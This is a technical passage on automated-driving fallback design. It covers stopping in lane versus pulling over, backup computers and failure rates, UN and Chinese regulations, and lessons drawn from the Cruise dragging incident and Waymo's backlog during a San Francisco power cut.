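The main danger of stopping in lane is being hit from behind. Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h stops just after a bend, and a driver following at the same speed first sees it from 120 metres away. If she takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², she hits the stationary car at 91 km/h. At 60 km/h, she would stop within about 53 metres. An in-lane stop is therefore easier to justify for BMW's traffic jam system than for a car that drives at 130 km/h.

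Reaching the shoulder takes much longer. Suppose the car starts in the middle lane and slows to 80 km/h at 2 m/s². It then spends 30 seconds finding gaps and crossing to the shoulder, where it brakes at 2.5 m/s². It stops after 46 seconds and almost a kilometre. It also needs a reliable view to the side and rear, and has to determine whether the shoulder is free.

Whether a car should stop in its lane or pull over depends on what still works. Suppose a car stopped in its lane has a 10 in 10,000 chance of a serious collision before help arrives. With all sensors working, pulling over and waiting on the shoulder might carry a risk of 1.5 in 10,000, making it almost seven times safer. If the car can no longer detect traffic behind it, the risk of pulling over might rise to 50 in 10,000, five times the risk of staying in the lane. These figures are invented, but a manufacturer would need real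 ones to defend its choice.

Doubts about the AI elements are a reason to choose the simpler stop, because if perception has become unreliable, a manoeuvre that demands more of it may make things worse. But the simplest stop could leave a car on a railway crossing, so one manoeuvre isn't enough for every road.

### Losing the main computer at 130 km/h

A fail-operational car must keep driving after a failure until it has completed its manoeuvre. Suppose the main computer stops working at 130 km/h on a bend with a radius of one kilometre. If the steering returns to straight ahead, the car drifts outwards. With 0.8 metres to spare on each side, as in the earlier lane-keeping example, it starts to leave its lane after 1.1 seconds.

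A second computer therefore has to take over well within a second. In an illustrative design, it does so in four steps:

1. The main computer sends a signal every 10 milliseconds. When five in a row are missing, the second computer treats the main one as failed. The car has travelled 1.8 metres.
2. The steering and brakes switch to commands from the second computer. They ignore the main computer from then on, in case it restarts and sends outdated commands.
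3. The second computer steers along a stopping path that it had ready before the failure, and corrects the path as the traffic changes.
4. When the car is stationary, it applies the parking brake and switches on the hazard lights.

The second computer must already be running when the main one fails. If it needed 20 seconds to start, the car would travel more than 700 metres in the meantime.

A stored path isn't enough by itself either. The stop takes 163 metres, so a car with only the minimum 150-metre sensor range of UN Regulation 157 would spend the last 13 metres on road its sensors had not yet covered when the computer failed. Another vehicle could also move into its path during the nine seconds. Some sensors must therefore stay connected to the second computer, and every later element in the chain needs a backup as well:

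| Part of the chain | What must survive | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A view of the lane and the road ahead, plus the sides and rear if the car is to change lanes | The second computer works but has no current picture of the traffic |
| Power | A separate supply that a short circuit in the main one cannot drain | The fault that stopped the main computer also stops its replacement |
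| Steering | A second motor, or a second set of windings in the same motor | The car cannot follow the bend, and nobody is holding the wheel |
| Braking | A second way to build up brake pressure without anyone pressing the pedal | The car keeps its speed |
| Data connections | A separate route from the second computer to the steering and brakes | Correct commands never arrive |

In an ordinary car, the driver is the backup for much of this list. If the power steering fails, the driver can still turn the wheel with more effort. A Level 3 system cannot rely on this backup while the driver is reading.

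Backup parts may be weaker than the main ones, but the car must allow for this before anything fails. Suppose an automated car and the vehicle ahead are both travelling at 130 km/h. The vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop at 7 m/s², which takes 93 metres, just as the automated car's main computer fails. If the backup brakes manage 4 m/s², the automated car needs a gap of 70 metres, roughly the usual two-second distance. At 3 m/s², it needs 124 metres. The weaker brakes would therefore determine how closely the car may follow other vehicles on every trip, even though it almost never uses them.

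### How often both computers fail

Suppose each computer fails once in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour). If the failures are independent, the chance that the second also fails during a 46-second manoeuvre is about one in eight million, and the car would lose both in this way about once in 800 billion hours.

The second computer can also fail before anyone needs it. If the car never tests it, it could stay broken for years without affecting normal driving. Over a vehicle life of 5,000 hours, it would be broken 2.5% of the time on average. The car would then lose both computers at a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 25 times the limit of 10⁻⁸ for random hardware failures at ASIL D. Testing the second computer at the start of every two-hour trip reduces the rate to about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

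Shared causes of failure are harder to remove. If 1% of the main computer's failures also disable the second one, for instance because both overheat in a shared housing, both computers fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times the limit. Separate cooling, power and wiring therefore matter more than further improving either computer.

### Two computers can make the same mistake

Duplicate hardware protects against broken parts, but not against a network that misses an obstacle on working hardware. If both computers run the same network on the same camera images, they make the same mistakes at the same time. If the network misses the stopped car in the half-blocked lane once in 10,000 encounters, so does the pair, although the formula for independent channels would predict once in 100 million.

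Comparing the two outputs doesn't reveal the error, because they agree. A comparison would catch a flipped bit in one computer, so it is a useful check on hardware. The classifier experiments described earlier suggest that running a different network on the second computer would help only somewhat.

A perception error may also never trigger the manoeuvre, because the main computer is still running and no signal is missing. Even if a monitor detects the problem, the second computer may have to steer to the shoulder using the same faulty perception. To cover such errors, the fallback needs a different source of information, such as a lidar channel that detects only solid objects in the vehicle's path.

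The draft UN rules distinguish redundancy from diversity, at least on paper. Under a proposed amendment from June 2026, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers would describe how a driving function responds to failures, with redundancy and diversity of systems listed as separate options. For example, adding a second computer of the same type provides redundancy without diversity.

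### From UN Regulation 157 to Regulation 185

UN Regulation 157, which sets the ten-second rule for handovers, has applied since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. Amendments that took effect on 4 January 2023 added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The regulation covers only lane-keeping systems that have a driver to fall back on.

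In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for broader rules in two parallel forms. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes their two classes of driving function. ADSF-1 needs a "fallback user" who can resume control on request, and ADSF-2 does not. If the fallback user of an ADSF-1 function is absent or doesn't respond, the car must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself.

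The two forms take effect differently. The forum's vote established Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), countries in the relevant agreement are then expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law, and must give notice if they cannot. UN Regulation 185 is the counterpart for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

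UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in roughly a month. The legal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives a later date for Regulation 185, in late January 2027. Countries have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do.

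Under the new rules, an automated system must drive at least as safely as a competent human driver, UN News reports. Approval depends more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. This suits minimal risk manoeuvres because no single test could cover a jam, a tunnel and an empty motorway. But two manufacturers could defend different stopping places on the same road, and the authority would have to judge both arguments.

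Whether functions with and without a fallback user should meet different standards remains an open question. Draft guidance had suggested that they could. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objected in April that both must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules after leaving their operational design domain. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the expert group had not fully explored the differences, so the preparatory discussions ended with a recommendation to leave out the explanation of them until the next phase of work.

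Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed clearer rules (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs) for a handover that fails halfway. The system would reduce its control gradually as the driver took over, and could increase it again if the car became unsafe. If time ran out before the driver was suitably engaged, the system would end the handover and start the fallback. These rules would cover a driver who grabs the wheel, turns it too far and lets go, which a simple switch from system to driver handles badly.

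### China's mandatory standard

China is preparing a mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4. Its representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

The car blogger 汽车显微镜 (2026) gives some of those details in *新国标对L3和L4级自动驾驶车辆分别提出了哪些硬件冗余要求？*, a post on the Chinese portal Sina. The post describes a standard that China's industry ministry has put out for public notice and that would apply to new cars from 1 July 2027. The figures are provisional because the post is a second-hand account and mixes the standard's requirements with the blogger's own engineering reasoning.

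On this account, a Level 3 car must give its driver at least ten seconds to take over after a failure or a loss of performance. A Level 4 car must carry out the minimal risk manoeuvre itself, at ASIL D, and should not rely on remote assistance to do so. Sensors must have a range of at least 130 metres ahead at 120 km/h and 50 metres at 60 km/h. A car travelling at 120 km/h covers 130 metres in 3.9 seconds, which is less than the ten seconds a Level 3 driver is given, so a Level 3 system must also deal with sudden obstacles itself.

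The standard reportedly names no sensor types, and a manufacturer may use cameras alone if it can make the safety case. But the blogger argues that Level 4 will need three kinds of sensor in practice. Camera and lidar both perform worse in heavy rain, and if the lidar then breaks down, the car needs a third sensor, such as radar, to reach the roadside.

The argument is right that a hardware fault can coincide with bad weather, and that separate analyses of each would miss the combination. Its case for then changing lanes and pulling over is less convincing, because a car that does so mainly on radar has no reliable second sensor to detect a vehicle the radar misses. Three sensors may be enough to detect danger and stop in the lane but not to reach the roadside, and an ASIL D rating for the manoeuvre would not establish how well the remaining perception works.

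### The Cruise collision

In October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). According to Cruise's recall report to the US road safety regulator, the robotaxi's collision detection had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The remedy was new software that would keep a robotaxi stationary after such a crash.

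Pulling over caused further injury here, although it is a sensible response to many minor collisions because it clears the lane and protects the occupants from traffic behind. The braking, steering and computers worked well enough to carry out the manoeuvre, so a fail-operational design would not have helped.

An analyst can find this hazard by applying system-theoretic process analysis to the fallback itself and asking when the command to pull over would be unsafe. One such case is when a person is under the car or touching it. This is so unlikely in ordinary driving that millions of uneventful roadside stops would provide almost no evidence about the hazard, but it is one of the most likely situations just after the car has hit a pedestrian. The fallback therefore needs its own estimates of how often each situation occurs, because the event that triggers the fallback changes the odds.

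The analysis also has to consider what the sensors can detect at that moment. A person under the bodywork may be outside the view of most of them, so detecting nobody is weak evidence that the way is clear. Under a safer rule, a car that was tracking a pedestrian close to its path and can no longer locate her after an impact would stay where it is. This rule depends on the tracker keeping her last position, which Uber's software failed to do before the Tempe crash when it changed an object's label.

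Staying put is also risky, because the car may block an ambulance or stand in fast traffic with passengers inside. On a city street, the likely result is congestion or a low-speed collision from behind, which is much less serious than driving over someone. On a motorway at night, the difference in severity is smaller, so engineers would have to repeat the analysis for each type of road.

Under the UN rules, a collision is one of the reasons for a fallback, but the reporting duties in those rules could miss part of what went wrong in San Francisco. Manufacturers have to report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that this item does not require a report if the car reaches that condition in an unsafe place, or if conflicts occur on the way there. A car that dragged someone and then stopped would have reached that condition,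 so a count of failed fallbacks would not include it, although the collision itself could still fall under other reporting duties.

The British paper also leaves open whether a driving function should switch off once the car has reached a mitigated risk condition. If the function switched off after every collision, the car could not move again without someone's permission. That would have prevented the dragging, but it would also leave more stationary cars waiting for a person to respond.

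### The San Francisco power cut

Robotaxi operators rely on remote staff for some decisions. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo says its robotaxis could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first. Many cars sent requests at once, which created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

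When a single car reaches a dark junction, stopping to request human help is a cautious fallback. The hazard appears only at the level of the fleet, because the same event makes hundreds of cars request help at once. This is another common-cause failure, in which there are too few people to respond to all the requests.

This can happen abruptly, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose ten assistants support 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once every five hours, and an answer takes 30 seconds. On average, the 200 requests per hour keep fewer than two assistants busy. Then a power cut affects 500 of the cars, each of which reaches a dark traffic light after every three minutes of driving and asks for confirmation. The ten assistants can answer 1,200 requests per hour, so each car gets an answer only once every 25 minutes and spends more than 21 of those minutes waiting.

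To answer everyone almost immediately, the operator would need more than 70 assistants for these cars alone. This need would not show up in an average response time from a normal week. A power cut can also disable parts of the mobile network, so some requests might never arrive.

Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the staff's workload but removes a human check on the cars' judgement at junctions where other drivers may behave unpredictably. Before dropping that check, an operator would want to know how often its staff had answered "no" to a car's request for confirmation. If they almost always agreed with the car, the check caused a lot of waiting but did little to improve safety.

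### What remote staff can and cannot do

The word "remote" covers very different jobs. A British working paper from October 2026, also in the GlobalAutoRegs summaries, proposes four categories:

| Category | What the remote person does | Who drives |
|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables the automated driving function until someone lifts the order | Nobody, once the car has stopped |
| Remote fleet management | Observes the vehicles | The system |
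| Remote assistance | Supplies information, such as whether a lane is closed | The system |
| Remote driving | Steers, accelerates and brakes | The remote person |

Waymo's confirmations at dark traffic lights fall under remote assistance. A remote assistant cannot prevent an immediate collision, because a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in the 30 seconds that an answer took in the example above. Even a remote driver who is already watching would see the road with some delay, and the car travels 3.5 metres in a quarter of a second. The car must therefore be able to stop by itself. Remote help can only shorten the stop or prevent an unnecessary one.

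Safety analysts should treat the assistant's answer as another input that can be wrong. An assistant looking at an image from the car's camera may miss the same badly lit obstacle that the car's network missed. The radiologists described earlier often accepted an AI's wrong suggestion, and an assistant who has just confirmed a hundred correct proposals may also accept a wrong one.

Regulators are still deciding what to require. The British paper suggests agreeing on the categories and definitions first, without imposing new duties. Later proposals could cover how an automated system must perform when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive, as happened during the power cut. In the United States, NHTSA opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 about updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The update could include a chapter on remote assistance and operational oversight. Comments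 are due by 31 July 2027, but the agency may extend the period.
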